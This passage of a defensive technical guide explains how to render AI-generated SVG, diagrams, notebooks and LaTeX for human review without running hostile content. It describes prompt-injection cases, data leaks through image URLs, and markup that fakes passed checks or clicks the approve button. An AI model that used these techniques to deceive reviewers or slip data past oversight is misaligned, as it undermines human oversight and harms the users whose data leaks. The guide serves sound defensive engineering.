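# Displaying SVG, notebooks, LaTeX and diagram code from an AI model without running it

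## What can go wrong when a reviewer opens a document

Review of untrusted output is a safeguard in which a person, the reviewer, inspects an AI model's work before it takes effect, assuming the work may be hostile. The model may produce hostile work on its own, or a third party may steer it with text in a web page or email that it reads while working, a technique called prompt injection.

Much of what AI models write needs a program to display it. This includes drawings in SVG, a text format for vector images, and diagrams in Mermaid, a short notation that a program turns into boxes and arrows. It also includes Jupyter notebooks, which mix prose, code and the saved results of that code, and papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language used in mathematics and physics. All of these are text files that look like harmless markup, but opening one in the wrong program or with the wrong settings can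 let its author run code, fetch a URL or read data.

The problem is older than language models. Jansen and Karygiannis (2000), writing for the US standards institute NIST, used the term active content for electronic documents that can carry out or trigger actions without a user's intervention. Their examples were Java applets, office macros and files in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages. NIST (2008) added that opening a file in a word processor may in effect run a program. The author of such a file may now be a language model. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in the web-security foundation's list of risks from language models, advises developers to treat the model like any other user and not to trust it by default.

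### From source to screen

A file's source is its text as the model wrote it, and the rendered view is what appears once a program has interpreted that text. In Markdown, the simple notation that chat models commonly use for headings and lists, the source of a picture is one line containing a web address. When a reviewer opens the rendered view, the browser contacts that address to fetch the picture before the reviewer sees it. A reviewer who reads the source instead can see the address without contacting it.

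The program that converts a file for display is called a renderer. Web browsers render HTML, Mermaid's drawing library renders Mermaid diagrams, and the TeX program compiles LaTeX. Some renderers run in the reviewer's browser and others run on a server. Where a renderer runs matters because a hostile file can normally access only what its renderer can access.

The NIST definition of active content is a little too narrow for review because it leaves out links that do harm only when clicked, and reviewers click on things. A better working definition covers any content that, once a program renders it, can run instructions, fetch an address, read data or act on a click.

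W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of a web address, such as https, example.com and 443. Browsers generally stop a document from one origin reading a document from another, so that a malicious site cannot interfere with the user's session on a legitimate one. But according to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, browsers still let a few tags load resources such as images and scripts from other origins. A document under review can therefore send a request for an image to another site, whether or not it can read the reply. Inline rendering, which means placing a document's markup directly in the viewer's own page, removes the protection entirely because the document then has the viewer's origin.

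Cross-site scripting (XSS) happens when an attacker gets content into someone else's page and the browser treats it as part of that page. According to OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, the name is a misnomer from early attacks that stole data between sites, and attackers can now also impersonate users and watch what they do.

Two common ways to make the markup itself safe are escaping and sanitising. Escaping replaces the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters, so the reader sees the source. Sanitising deletes dangerous elements and attributes and keeps the rest, so it is used when the formatting has to be preserved. OWASP recommends a sanitiser called DOMPurify, and says developers must patch any sanitiser regularly because browsers change and people keep finding ways to bypass it.

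A sandboxed frame is a page within a page (an HTML iframe) whose sandbox attribute removes rights from the inner page, such as the right to run scripts or share the outer page's origin. The builder can restore individual rights, and how safe the frame is depends on which ones.

A content security policy is a rule that a server sends with a page to tell the browser which scripts, images and connections to allow. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) describes it as a second layer of defence. It limits the harm once hostile content has got in, but does not replace checking and escaping the content beforehand.

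### Six questions to put to a format

The questions below apply to a format together with the exact way of displaying it. For example, an SVG file that is inert in one kind of embedding can run scripts in another, so whether it is safe depends on how the viewer displays it.

1. **Does displaying it run the author's instructions?** If it does, the author acts with the reviewer's powers. The power that matters most on a review screen is the approve button, and a script running in the viewer's own page can press it. Such a script can usually do most of the other things on this list as well, so a yes here goes a long way towards settling the matter. Where the renderer runs on a server, the author gains a foothold on that server.

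2. **Does it send an outbound request?** An outbound request is any network request that the document causes, and it gives the author a message to the outside world. The address itself can carry data, so it makes no difference whether anything useful comes back.

3. **Does it read files or session data?** A document that cannot read anything can give away only what its author knew when writing it. One that can read gains new material: the cookies by which a site recognises the logged-in reviewer, other outputs waiting in the same queue, or a configuration file with passwords on the machine that compiles the document. The author still needs a way to get the material out, and an outbound request is the obvious one. The finished page will do too, if the author gets to see it.

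4. **Does it change or cover the rest of the screen?** This often takes no script at all, only styling that reaches beyond the document's own area. The author gains a reviewer who misreads the situation. A document might cover a warning, or paint a notice that all automatic checks have passed. It might also lay something over the page so that a click lands on a button the reviewer did not mean to press. That last trick is clickjacking, and Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, count it among the old web attacks that the use of language models brings back.

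5. **Does it act on a click?** Here the author gains the reviewer's help. A link can lead to a false sign-in page, or carry data in its address just as an image can. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, included phishing links disguised as references among the attacks they designed for an AI research assistant. It was a sensible choice, because following up references is part of a careful reviewer's job.

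6. **Does it exhaust the machine?** A few lines of source can expand into a drawing with millions of elements, or start a compilation that never finishes. The author gains delay, and possibly more than that. If a document freezes the screen, somebody with a queue to clear may pass it unread, and a badly built pipeline may let it through when the viewer times out. A crash has to count as a failed review.

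### What one image address can carry

Leaks through image addresses deserve some arithmetic, because they look trivial and need neither a script nor a click. Suppose a model has read a confidential file and then writes a report with one picture in it, and the picture's address is 2,000 characters long. Base64url, a standard encoding, represents any data with an alphabet of 64 characters that are all legal in a web address. Since 64 is 2 to the power of 6, each character stands for 6 bits:

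2,000 characters × 6 bits = 12,000 bits = 1,500 bytes

The scheme and host name take up part of the address, so the capacity is slightly lower. If they need 40 characters, 1,470 bytes remain, enough for around 245 words of English or 45 secret keys of 32 bytes each. Twenty pictures can carry about twenty times as much, and each can be a single transparent pixel, invisible to a reviewer.

Limiting the length of addresses does not solve this, because an address with room for 100 characters of data still carries 75 bytes, enough for two of those keys, and the author can use more pictures to send more. Even a request with no data in it lets the server's owner see that somebody opened the file, and when. If each document contains a different address, the requests also show which documents people open. Marketers have long used the same method to count how many people read their emails.

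If a document can't run a script, the address is fixed when the model writes it and can hold only what the model knew at that point. That can still include sensitive material. In one scenario in OWASP's entry, a tool summarises a web page that contains hidden instructions, and the model picks out sensitive material from the page or the user's conversation, encodes it and sends it to the attacker's server. Ghosh and colleagues similarly judge that, in the worst case, an agent that has access to private data and readily renders Markdown links poses a serious risk of leaks. If the document can run a script, it can build the address when it is displayed, using whatever the page can read.

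The safe policy is to display a document without sending a request to any address its author chose. Under a weaker policy, the builder would have to decide how many bytes are acceptable to send.

### Why review is harder than ordinary web security

Much of the standard advice on cross-site scripting assumes that a developer wrote the page and left places in it for other people's data, such as a name, a comment or a search term. The developer knows whether each place is in the text, an attribute or a style rule, and escapes the data accordingly. OWASP also lists places where escaping doesn't reliably protect the page, such as directly inside a script or stylesheet, and tells developers to put no outside data there. All of a document under review is outside data, including its structure, which is often what the reviewer wants to see. Escaping the whole document is safe, but the reviewer then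 sees only the source of a diagram, which may or may not be good enough.

The model that wrote the document may also know the renderer. Popular renderers are public software with public lists of past flaws, and a model may well have seen both in its training data or in the files it works with. That knowledge could help it tailor an attack. In their tests of the research assistant, Ghosh and colleagues required each attack to fit the application, the point of entry and the goal, because attacks that do not fit are unlikely to succeed and give a false impression of robustness. They argue that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can show an upper limit on a system's security but can never prove the system secure. They were writing about text that misleads an AI agent, but the same reasoning applies to markup that misleads a browser, so a viewer that withstands last year's attack files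 may still fail against new ones.

Screening a model's input is not enough to keep harmful markup out of its output. Singh and colleagues, in a survey of 105 studies, point out that the model can itself generate the markup. An input filter that looks for scripts may find none, because the model has not written them yet. They give the example of a bank's chatbot that puts unsanitised HTML in its answers and exposes the customer's session. The example is constructed, so it shows how such an attack works but does not show how often one happens.

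A reviewer cannot decline to open the file. The closest precedent is scientific peer review, where a stranger with an interest in the verdict sends a document to someone whose task is to read it. *Information Flow in the Peer-Reviewing Process* (Backes, Dürmuth and Unruh, 2007) showed, with a demonstration, that a maliciously prepared PostScript paper could compromise the reviewer's anonymity. Reviewers of model output usually have more to lose than anonymity, since they are logged in and have the authority to approve things.

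The builder of a review screen can adopt strict protections that are often impractical on a public website. OWASP notes that companies are reluctant to turn away customers with outdated browsers, or to break old applications, for the sake of a strict content security policy. A review screen may have only twenty users, so its builder can require a current browser, refuse whole formats and switch off features that a public site would need, without losing customers.

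### Formats inside formats

Many of these formats can contain others, so a builder who allows one to be displayed also allows whatever it contains to be displayed, unless they specify otherwise.

| Outer format | What it can hold | How the inner part comes alive |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | Mermaid source, in a labelled code block | The viewer passes the block to Mermaid, which draws a diagram as SVG |
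| Mermaid | HTML, in the labels of the diagram | Depending on its settings, Mermaid copies the label's markup into the drawing |
| Jupyter notebook | SVG, as a saved result | The viewer draws the saved image without running any of the notebook's code |
| SVG | HTML, in an element meant for foreign content | The browser lays out the HTML inside the picture |

The formats in these rows can be nested. A Markdown report can hold a Mermaid diagram with HTML in a label, which Mermaid draws as an SVG containing that HTML. Three programs process the text along the way (the Markdown converter, Mermaid and the browser), and each part may be ordinary input for the program that handles it. A notebook adds an outer layer, since its prose is Markdown.

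The sanitiser therefore has to run after the last conversion, on the exact markup that is about to enter the page. If it runs just after the Markdown step, it leaves the Mermaid code block alone because the block is still only text. Mermaid generates the HTML later, when it draws the diagram. OWASP warns more generally that developers can easily undo the protection if they modify content after sanitising it, or pass it to a library that does.

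Nesting also occurs inside a single HTML attribute, which can hold JavaScript that runs on an event such as a click. The browser turns any escaped characters in the attribute back into ordinary ones before passing the result to the JavaScript interpreter, so escaping text for HTML does not stop it from running as JavaScript.

### Choosing the renderer from a fixed list

A viewer has to choose a renderer for each file it receives, and it could do this by guessing the format from the content. Browsers have long done so because many web servers send the wrong MIME type, the label (image/png, for example) that names a file's format. According to WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, the standard that now governs this guessing, browser makers had no clear specification to follow and had to reverse-engineer each other's methods. The results differed, and some of the differences had security implications. In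 the worst case, a non-malicious server, such as one behind a review screen, accepts a file from an untrusted source and sends it out as an image, the browser interprets the bytes as HTML, and a script in the file runs with that server's origin.

Guessing a file's type wrongly can do harm even when the file is not treated as HTML. *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* (2016) links this problem to polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format, and describes cases where the browser mistakes content for another type and an attacker extracts data from it without cross-site scripting. Better guessing would not fix this, because the file's author controls the bytes the viewer guesses from, and a polyglot may have two correct types.

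The alternative to guessing a document's type is a short table, written in advance by the builder, that assigns a renderer to each permitted type. The viewer looks up the declared type and uses the matching renderer, or shows escaped text if the type isn't in the table. The declaration usually comes from the document's author too, as the label on a Markdown code block or a type field in a notebook, so it may be false. But a false label gains the author very little. If a web page is labeled as a PNG, the viewer sends it to a PNG decoder, which rejects it. The viewer should then report an error or show the source. It should not try other renderers until one works, because that would be guessing again. Each renderer in the table must also be safe for any input, including bytes that don't match their label.

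The table should list individual types, not families of types. The WHATWG standard defines an image type as any type whose label starts with "image", and the scriptable types as HTML, PDF and everything based on XML, a general markup syntax. SVG's label is image/svg+xml, so it belongs to both groups, and a builder who permits "all images" also permits a format that can contain scripts. Checking a file's opening bytes does not solve this problem. The standard's table of image signatures covers Windows icons and cursors, BMP, GIF, WebP, PNG and JPEG, but not SVG, so a signature can help show that a file is a PNG but not that it is a harmless SVG. File extensions are worse, and the standard describes them as "unreliable and easily spoofed".

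The browser may override the viewer's choice of content type. The server can prevent this by sending the response header `X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff`. According to MDN's *X-Content-Type-Options header*, browsers should then keep to the declared type, and they refuse a script or stylesheet sent with the wrong one.

Nested content has to be checked against the same list of allowed types as a separate file. A Markdown converter should check the list when it reaches a block labeled "mermaid", and a notebook viewer should check it for every saved output. The builder may well allow SVG as a separate file but not inside a notebook, because different renderers with different settings handle the two. Plain text is fairly safe to allow, provided that the viewer only ever shows it as text. LaTeX source is also plain text, but compiling it can run commands on the machine that compiles it.

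## SVG images: the same file is harmless or dangerous depending on how it is embedded

An SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file holds instructions, such as "a circle of this radius at this position", which the browser draws at whatever size the page needs. A PNG file stores a grid of coloured pixels instead.

SVG is closely related to HTML, and browsers process the two with much of the same code. In *Crouching Tiger* (2011), Heiderich, Frosch and colleagues found that many websites treated SVG files as plain pictures, and argued that developers should treat them as complete web applications in a single file. Whether an SVG file acts as a picture or an application depends on how the viewer's page embeds it, because the browser turns most of the format's abilities on or off accordingly.

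### What an SVG file can contain

Shapes, text and colours do nothing except appear. The format also allows:

- script elements, whose JavaScript runs when the browser loads the file
- event-handler attributes, which attach JavaScript to a shape and run it on an event such as a click
- external references, which are addresses of pictures, fonts, style sheets or other SVG files that the browser fetches to complete the drawing
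- style sheets in CSS, the language that sets colours, sizes and positions on web pages
- links, which can make any shape clickable
- animation, which needs no JavaScript because SVG has its own elements for changing an attribute over time
- HTML inside an element called `foreignObject`, including paragraphs, forms and further frames

These features can be combined. Heiderich and colleagues found that an animation element could give an existing link a new address after the file had loaded, or attach an event handler to a shape that had none. Anyone reviewing the source would therefore have to check the animations as well as the links.

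An unusual feature proves little, though. The same researchers examined 105,509 SVG files from Wikipedia and found `foreignObject` in a large share of them, because the drawing program Adobe Illustrator stores its own data there.

### The processing modes

W3C's *SVG Integration* (editor's draft, 14 September 2025) sorts the features that matter for security into four groups and defines processing modes in which a browser turns each group on or off. Three of these modes matter here.

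| Processing mode | Script | External references | Animation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic interactive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Secure animated | no | no | yes | no |
| Secure static | no | no | no | no |

Interaction covers what the browser does in response to the mouse or keyboard, including following links and selecting text. When external references are disabled, the browser must treat each one as a network request that failed and returned no data.

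W3C has also put the modes into the SVG 2 standard, and W3C's *Chapter 2* of that standard adds the effect of a sandboxed frame. The two documents together give this mapping:

| How the viewer shows the file | Intended mode |
|---|---|
| Markup placed inline in the page | The mode of the page itself, normally dynamic interactive |
| `object`, `embed` or `iframe` element | Dynamic interactive |
| `iframe` with an empty `sandbox` attribute | Dynamic interactive, minus script |
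| `img` element | Secure animated, or secure static where animation cannot run |
| CSS background image | The same as `img` |
| File opened in its own tab | Dynamic interactive |

HTML inside `foreignObject` gets the same restrictions as the SVG around it. If the viewer shows a file through `img`, a form inside the drawing may still appear, but the reviewer can't type in it.

An SVG loaded with `object`, `embed` or an ordinary `iframe` is a separate document, and the address it came from determines its origin. This protects the surrounding page only if the viewer serves the file from a different origin. If the file is on the viewer's own host, its script has the viewer's origin and can access the surrounding page, including the approve button.

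The empty `sandbox` attribute stops the script, but links still work, and the mode still allows external references. This resolves the first of the six questions, whether displaying the file runs the author's instructions, but not the second, about outbound requests.

### How firm the img rule is

The standards for preventing an SVG in an `img` element from running scripts, making requests or responding to clicks are less binding than the table suggests. The draft places no binding requirements on HTML or CSS, though its editors hope those standards will eventually refer to it. Beside their definition of external references, the editors comment, "This is all too handwavy", and they suggest starting again from Fetch, the standard that governs how browsers make requests. SVG 2 is slightly stricter, with a binding rule for SVG's own `image` element, but it describes the secure modes only as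 expected behavior for HTML's `img`.

According to WHATWG's *Embedded content*, the address in an HTML `img` element must lead to an image that is neither interactive nor scripted. This rule applies to whoever writes the page, but someone who submits a hostile file has no reason to follow it, so the protection depends on what browsers do.

*SVG as an Image*, a page on web.nodejs.cn that mirrors Mozilla's documentation, lists the limits that Firefox places on an SVG used as an image. JavaScript does not run, and external resources do not load unless they are embedded in the file as `data:` URLs, which contain the encoded content. Safari's engine, WebKit, has a similar rule. In a 2014 WebKit bug report, a developer found that a picture nested in an SVG appeared when the SVG was inline or in an `object`, `embed` or `iframe`, but not when it was in an `img`. An engineer replied that the engine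 accepts only `data:` URLs for such pictures.

The rule on requests protects privacy. Pieters (2024) explained in a standards discussion that forums could once let users post images without worry, because image formats then couldn't do anything. An SVG that loads external resources could "phone home", perhaps when a reader scrolls it into view. Firefox once allowed such loads. Its engineers first considered permitting them only from the same domain, then chose to block them all (Mozilla, *SVG-as-an-image can load resources from other domains*).

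Browser makers also share a test for the `img` rule. Chenney, in *CSS Image Test*, lays an SVG with external images over a green square, and a browser passes if the result looks the same as a reference page. The test compares only pictures, so a browser that contacted the outside server and then drew nothing would also pass, though for a reviewer the contact itself is the leak. Firefox has had a flaw of this kind, which alex reported in *SVG-as-an-image sends requests for external files*. It sent requests for files referenced from inside a data: URL. Mozilla rated the flaw high and fixed it in version 50.1 (CVE-2016-9900). A builder who wants to rely on the `img` rule should check network requests as well as what appears on screen.

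Browsers have also failed to enforce the script half of the rule. In 2011 Heiderich and colleagues could make Opera start Flash, Java and PDF content from an SVG in an `img` element, without any action by the visitor. Early test versions of Firefox 4 had similar faults. The damage was limited because any JavaScript that did run was usually in a separate blank context and couldn't reach the page showing the image. Those browsers and plugins are long gone, but flaws still appear in browsers' SVG code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14016* (2026), a copy of the public record, describes one in Chrome before version 150 that let a crafted web page leak data from other origins.

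Based on these records, I would still make `img` the default if the only choice were how to embed a live SVG.

Browsers run scripts in inline SVG by design. They are meant to block scripts in an SVG loaded through an `img` element, so a script that runs there is a browser bug, which the vendor fixes.

### Opening the image in its own tab

The restrictions come from how the page embeds the SVG, so they end when the reviewer right-clicks the picture and opens it in a new tab. The browser then treats the SVG as a full document. A careful reviewer could easily do this, for example to see a small chart at full size.

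Willison (2024), in *Mastodon discussion about sandboxing SVG data*, published a test page with a scripted SVG in an `img` element. The script did nothing on the page but ran when he opened the image in a new tab. The image was a `data:` URL, and the browser did not give the opened file the test page's origin.

That last detail matters on a review screen because, if the viewer stores the SVG at an ordinary address on its own host, the new tab has the viewer's origin and the script can send an approval in the reviewer's name. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14202* (2025) describes a similar attack on a bookmark manager. An attacker uploaded an SVG with a script. When an administrator viewed the file, the script fetched the token that the site used to verify requests, then changed the administrator's password to take over the account.

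A data: URL or a separate host with no login avoids this. The server can also send the file with a content security policy that includes the `sandbox` directive, which stops scripts when a browser opens the file as a document. Even without the viewer's origin, a script in a new tab can send requests and show a fake sign-in page, so it is better to offer a zoom control so that reviewers have less reason to open the tab.

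Heiderich and colleagues built files that exploit this difference. In browsers that used Firefox's engine, their "SVG chameleons" looked like ordinary pictures when embedded but turned into HTML pages with scripts when opened directly. They also warned that double-clicking a saved SVG usually opens it in the browser, and that in some browsers of that time its script could then try to read neighbouring files on the disk.

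### Two chat products that drew SVG inline

The following two cases come from public vulnerability databases. In each, the product put a model's SVG directly into its own page.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), ChatGPT up to 30 March 2025 rendered SVG documents inline instead of showing them as text in a code block. This allowed HTML injection in most modern browsers, so an SVG's author could add text, links or forms to the page. The record does not report that scripts ran. It cites one post, whose URL describes ChatGPT as a potential phishing vector. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scores the flaw at 6.5 out of 10 and lists no exploitation. Even without scripts, HTML injection is dangerous because a fake sign-in form inside a chat answer appears under the product's real web address.

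The second case was in Lobe Chat, an open-source chat application that can display part of a model's answer, called an artifact, as something other than plain text. *CVE-2025-59417*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the flaw. When a model's answer contained an artifact labelled as SVG, the application passed it to its SVG component. That component inserted the markup into the page with `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, a feature of the React programming library that does not clean the markup. This allowed cross-site scripting, which an attacker could escalate to running code on the user's machine. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.129.4.

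An attacker could exploit the flaw without controlling the model. According to the NVD entry, getting content into the chat was enough, for instance through a compromised MCP server (a program that supplies a model with tools and data) or a web page containing a prompt injection.

Lobe Chat chose its renderer by declared type, as a viewer should, but its SVG renderer was unsafe and let the script in the hostile file run. Displaying the file in an `img` element would have prevented this.

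### Harm without a script

A builder might keep SVG inline and rely on a content security policy to block every script, but that would leave several of the six questions open.

The simplest problem with an inline SVG is that the browser applies any style sheet inside it to the whole page, so a single rule can hide the viewer's warnings or give a failed check the colour of a passed one. Style rules can also leak small amounts of information from the page. A rule can load a background image only if some element has a certain attribute value, so whoever runs the image's server learns from the request that the value is there.

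HTML inside `foreignObject` can also cover other parts of the page, visibly or invisibly. Mozilla's *Firefox3.1/SVG CSS Security Review* noted that masks, filters and clipping can make an element invisible while it still receives input, which is enough for clickjacking.

Filters are the newest of these problems. An SVG filter calculates new pixels from those in part of a page, usually to add a blur or a shadow. lyra.horse's *SVG clickjacking* (2025) showed that a web page could apply filters to a frame containing another site, whose contents the page was not allowed to read. Without any JavaScript, a chain of filters can test the colour of chosen pixels, combine the results with logical operations such as AND and NOT, and show the user a different picture depending on the outcome.

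Ordinary clickjacking works for one or two clicks, since the false page can't react to what happens in the site beneath it. SVG filters remove this limit, so when a dialog opens in the hidden site, the false page can show the next step. The researcher demonstrated this on Google Docs by having the user click a button, type what looked like a captcha and click again. Google paid a $3,133.70 reward.

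The technique has limits. A filter cannot send out the pixels it reads, so a person has to pass the data on, for instance by retyping a code or scanning a QR code the filter draws. The target site must also allow other sites to frame it. In rebane2001's Firefox bug report, *SVG filters can be applied to cross-origin iframes, enabling SVG clickjacking*, one commenter objected that attackers could already lay HTML over a frame, and that sites with sensitive pages should forbid framing. The researcher replied that ordinary overlays cannot read pixels or respond to them. That is correct, but forbidding framing is still good advice for a review screen. The viewer should send the `X-Frame-Options` header, which tells browsers not to show it inside other sites.

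*Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) cites SVG clickjacking as a reason to stop applying filters to embedded plugins and to frames that are sandboxed or come from another origin. Chrome's release notes (2026) list the change in version 150, dated 30 June 2026. Safari already blocked filters on frames from other origins, while Firefox still allowed them in April 2026.

The change in Chrome protects the content inside those frames. The viewer's status line and buttons are usually not in a frame, so an inline SVG can still define a filter and apply it to them with a style rule. When the SVG is loaded in an `img` element, its filters can affect only the image's own pixels.

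Even with `img`, two of the six questions remain partly open. The first is whether the file can change what the screen shows. Animation can run, so a chart can show one figure while the reviewer reads it and another a minute later. Grida's *untrusted svg rendering*, a survey of methods by the makers of a design tool, describes animation as off in this context, but under SVG 2 it should run wherever the page supports it, so a builder should assume that it does. The second is whether the file can exhaust the viewer's resources. SVG 2 sets no maximum for the number of elements or the amount of text in a file, so the viewer has to set its own.

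### One file shown in three ways

Suppose a model delivers a bar chart of quarterly sales as an SVG file, which the viewer stores on its own host. The file has five features besides the bars:

- a script that shows the exact figure when the mouse passes over a bar, and also presses the approve button
- a company logo that loads from an outside server
- a style rule that hides anything the page has marked as a warning
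- a link on each bar
- an animation that replaces one of the figures after thirty seconds

| Feature | Inline | `object` | `img` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Runs and can press the button | Runs and can press the button, because the file shares the viewer's origin | Does not run |
| Outside logo | Browser requests it | Browser requests it | Browser does not request it |
| Style rule | Hides the viewer's warnings | Affects only the chart | Affects only the chart |
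| Links | Work | Work | Do nothing |
| Animation | Runs | Runs | Runs |

If the viewer's own JavaScript inserts SVG markup through `innerHTML`, the browser does not run script elements in it, but it does run event-handler attributes. A builder who tests inline rendering with only a script element may see nothing happen and wrongly conclude that inline rendering is safe.

Moving the file to another host would make embedding with `object` safer because the script could no longer reach the approve button, though it could still send requests. With `img`, only the animation still runs, and converting the chart to pixels would remove it.

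With `img`, the reviewer can't hover to see exact figures, follow links, or select and copy text, and there is a gap where the logo should be. The bars and labels remain, and they stay sharp at any size. Most pictures lose little this way. None of the Wikipedia files that Heiderich and colleagues analysed used a script element, and only two used the animation elements they looked for. Their cleaning tool left the appearance of 98.5% of the files unchanged. These results somewhat understate the loss, because Wikipedia already claimed to block uploads with scripts, and a model asked for an interactive dashboard will use more of these features than people drawing maps and flags did in 2011.

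More seriously, a reviewer who sees the chart in an `img` element can't tell what the browser has switched off. If the reviewer approves the chart and somebody places it inline on the company's website, the script, the outside request and the style rule will all start working for visitors. The viewer should therefore list the file's scripts, event handlers and addresses as plain text beside the picture, or the system should also publish the chart only through `img`.

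## Filtering markup and using sandboxed frames

An `img` element works for a drawing, but a report with headings and tables must be rendered as HTML, and a Mermaid diagram needs a script to draw it. The two main tools for such documents are a sanitiser and a sandboxed frame. The sanitiser comes first because its output goes into the frame.

### How a sanitiser cleans a document

Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, divides the usual procedure into six steps. He is one of the people writing the standard for a sanitiser built into the browser. A library such as DOMPurify carries out the first four steps:

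1. It takes the markup as a string of text.
2. It parses the text into a tree of elements.
3. It goes through the tree and deletes whatever its rules forbid.
4. It writes the remaining tree out as text again.

The viewer assigns this text to a part of its page. The browser then parses it again (step 5) and inserts the resulting elements (step 6).

The rules in step 3 can be a block-list, which names what to delete, or an allow-list, which names what to keep. Allow-lists are safer because browsers keep gaining new elements and attributes, and a block-list lets each one through until somebody adds it. People also forget to list existing ones. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, describes a gap of this kind in DOMPurify. The library checked attribute values against a pattern of risky element names that omitted five, including `noscript` and `iframe`. An attacker could run a script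 if the application placed the cleaned markup inside one of those elements. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-0540, in versions 2.5.9 and 3.3.2.

An allow-list can still include an unsafe element. DOMPurify 3.4.4 allowed the `selectedcontent` element by default. Browsers fill this element with a copy of the chosen option in a drop-down menu. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47423* (2026), they could repeat the copy after sanitisation and reintroduce unsanitised markup. The record lists a severity score of 8.2 out of 10, and version 3.4.5 fixes the flaw.

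A review screen with its own short allow-list would have avoided that flaw. Paragraphs, headings, lists, tables, emphasis and code blocks are enough for most reports. DOMPurify is designed to stop cross-site scripting and by default keeps images from outside addresses, so the list should leave out `img`. It should also leave out style sheets and the `style` and `class` attributes. A document placed in the viewer's page could otherwise use the right class name to display the green badge that marks a passed check. The viewer can replace each link with plain text showing its full address.

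Builders should filter markup with a maintained library rather than write their own sanitiser. In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, Klein, Barber and colleagues (2022) studied sanitisers written by website developers. The researchers could automatically generate working exploits for 51.3% of the vulnerable ones, and most of the sanitisers were too specialised to stop an attack in a slightly different context.

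### Why the browser may parse the result differently

Steps 2 and 5 both parse the document, and they can produce different trees. HTML parsing never fails, because browsers repair faulty markup instead of rejecting it. For example, the standard does not allow a `div` directly inside a table, so the browser moves it in front of the table. A sanitiser has to make every such repair exactly as the browser does, or the reviewer's browser will display a different tree from the one the sanitiser checked.

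Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, measured how often this happens. They wrote a program that starts with a simple element containing a script and surrounds it with up to 25 layers of hard-to-parse markup. They passed the results through 11 sanitisers in five programming languages and loaded the output in the three main browser engines. Every sanitiser parsed some input wrongly and deleted harmless content as a result. The program automatically bypassed nine of the 11.

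Klein's slides on the same research, *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, report 16 new bypasses and an average similarity below 60% between how sanitisers and browsers parsed the test inputs. Two libraries, sanitize-html and Loofah, had no bypasses. The inputs were deliberately difficult, so the figure does not mean that sanitisers misread 40% of ordinary pages, but a hostile author can also choose difficult input.

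SVG and mathematical notation are particularly hard to sanitise because the browser parses their contents by different rules from ordinary HTML. For example, the browser treats everything inside an `iframe` element as text in ordinary HTML, but as markup inside a formula. A sanitiser that lacks the rules for formulas classes this content as harmless text and copies it unchanged, and the browser then parses it as live elements.

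The `noscript` element is another common cause. Browsers parse its contents as text when scripts are on and as markup when they are off, and a sanitiser may assume the wrong setting. A list from TU Braunschweig, where Klein and Johns worked, includes flaws with this element in AntiSamy, Typo3's HTML Sanitizer and the Ruby library sanitize.

One of the vulnerable sites in Klein's slides was HotCRP, where researchers review papers submitted to conferences. Klein set up a test conference there and found he could get a script past the site's sanitiser. Conferences on the site share login data, so such a script could log a visitor out, capture the password at the next login and open everything that person had access to.

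A sanitiser on a server can't avoid the problem completely. Klein and Johns point out that it would need information about the reader's browser, the parsing mode that browser will use and where in the page the result will go. It is therefore better to run the sanitiser in the reviewer's browser, where DOMPurify can use the browser's own parser. Where the application inserts the result still matters. OSV's *CVE-2026-65914* (2026) describes markup that was safe when DOMPurify returned it but became dangerous when an application put it inside certain other elements.

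Two further DOMPurify advisories affect review screens. DOMPurify normally checks for SVG animations that rewrite a link's address. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package*, this check does nothing when the application allows animation and parses its input as XHTML, a stricter form of HTML. OSV's *CVE-2026-65904* reports that DOMPurify up to 3.3.3 could return elements from another frame uncleaned, which affects viewers that clean elements directly inside a frame. DOMPurify's developers considered this outside what the library is meant to protect against. A builder can avoid both problems by giving DOMPurify text rather than elements and having it parsed as ordinary HTML.

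DOMPurify is still a reasonable choice despite this record. Cure53's *DOMPurify* documentation describes automated tests on nine combinations of browser and operating system for every change, and further tests on browser engines about three years old. A home-made sanitiser is unlikely to get that much testing. But a builder still has to plan for a harmful document getting past DOMPurify.

### The browser's own sanitiser

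The built-in Sanitizer API avoids the second parse. The viewer calls `setHTML()` on the element that will hold the document, and the browser parses the text once in the context of that element, cleans the tree and inserts it. Braun first wanted a function that returned cleaned text, like DOMPurify's. He and his colleagues instead chose a method that returns nothing, because a developer could put returned text in the wrong place.

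The default settings are strict. In the example in Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, the browser keeps a heading and deletes the image inside it. Developers can supply their own list of allowed elements, but allowing images can make outbound requests possible again. Mozilla suggests combining the method with Trusted Types, a browser feature that can block `innerHTML` and other unsafe ways of inserting markup. If a programmer later forgets the sanitiser, the browser then raises an error instead of letting the mistake create a vulnerability.

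Browser support for the Sanitizer API was still incomplete in 2026. Firefox added it first, in version 148 in February. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* also lists Chrome and Edge from version 146, but Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* lists only Firefox. Both show no support in Safari. A viewer should check that the browser supports the API before displaying anything, and show the source if it doesn't. Falling back to `innerHTML` would leave reviewers using those browsers without the API's protection.

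### Content that appears before it is cleaned

Even a good sanitiser doesn't help if the browser displays the document before the sanitiser runs. The security company Varonis discovered this fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, and described it in *SearchLeak* (2026). According to The Next Web, Microsoft assigned it CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical.

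The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website, with a search query in the link. When the victim clicked it, Copilot followed the query as instructions. It searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image whose URL included the title of an email.

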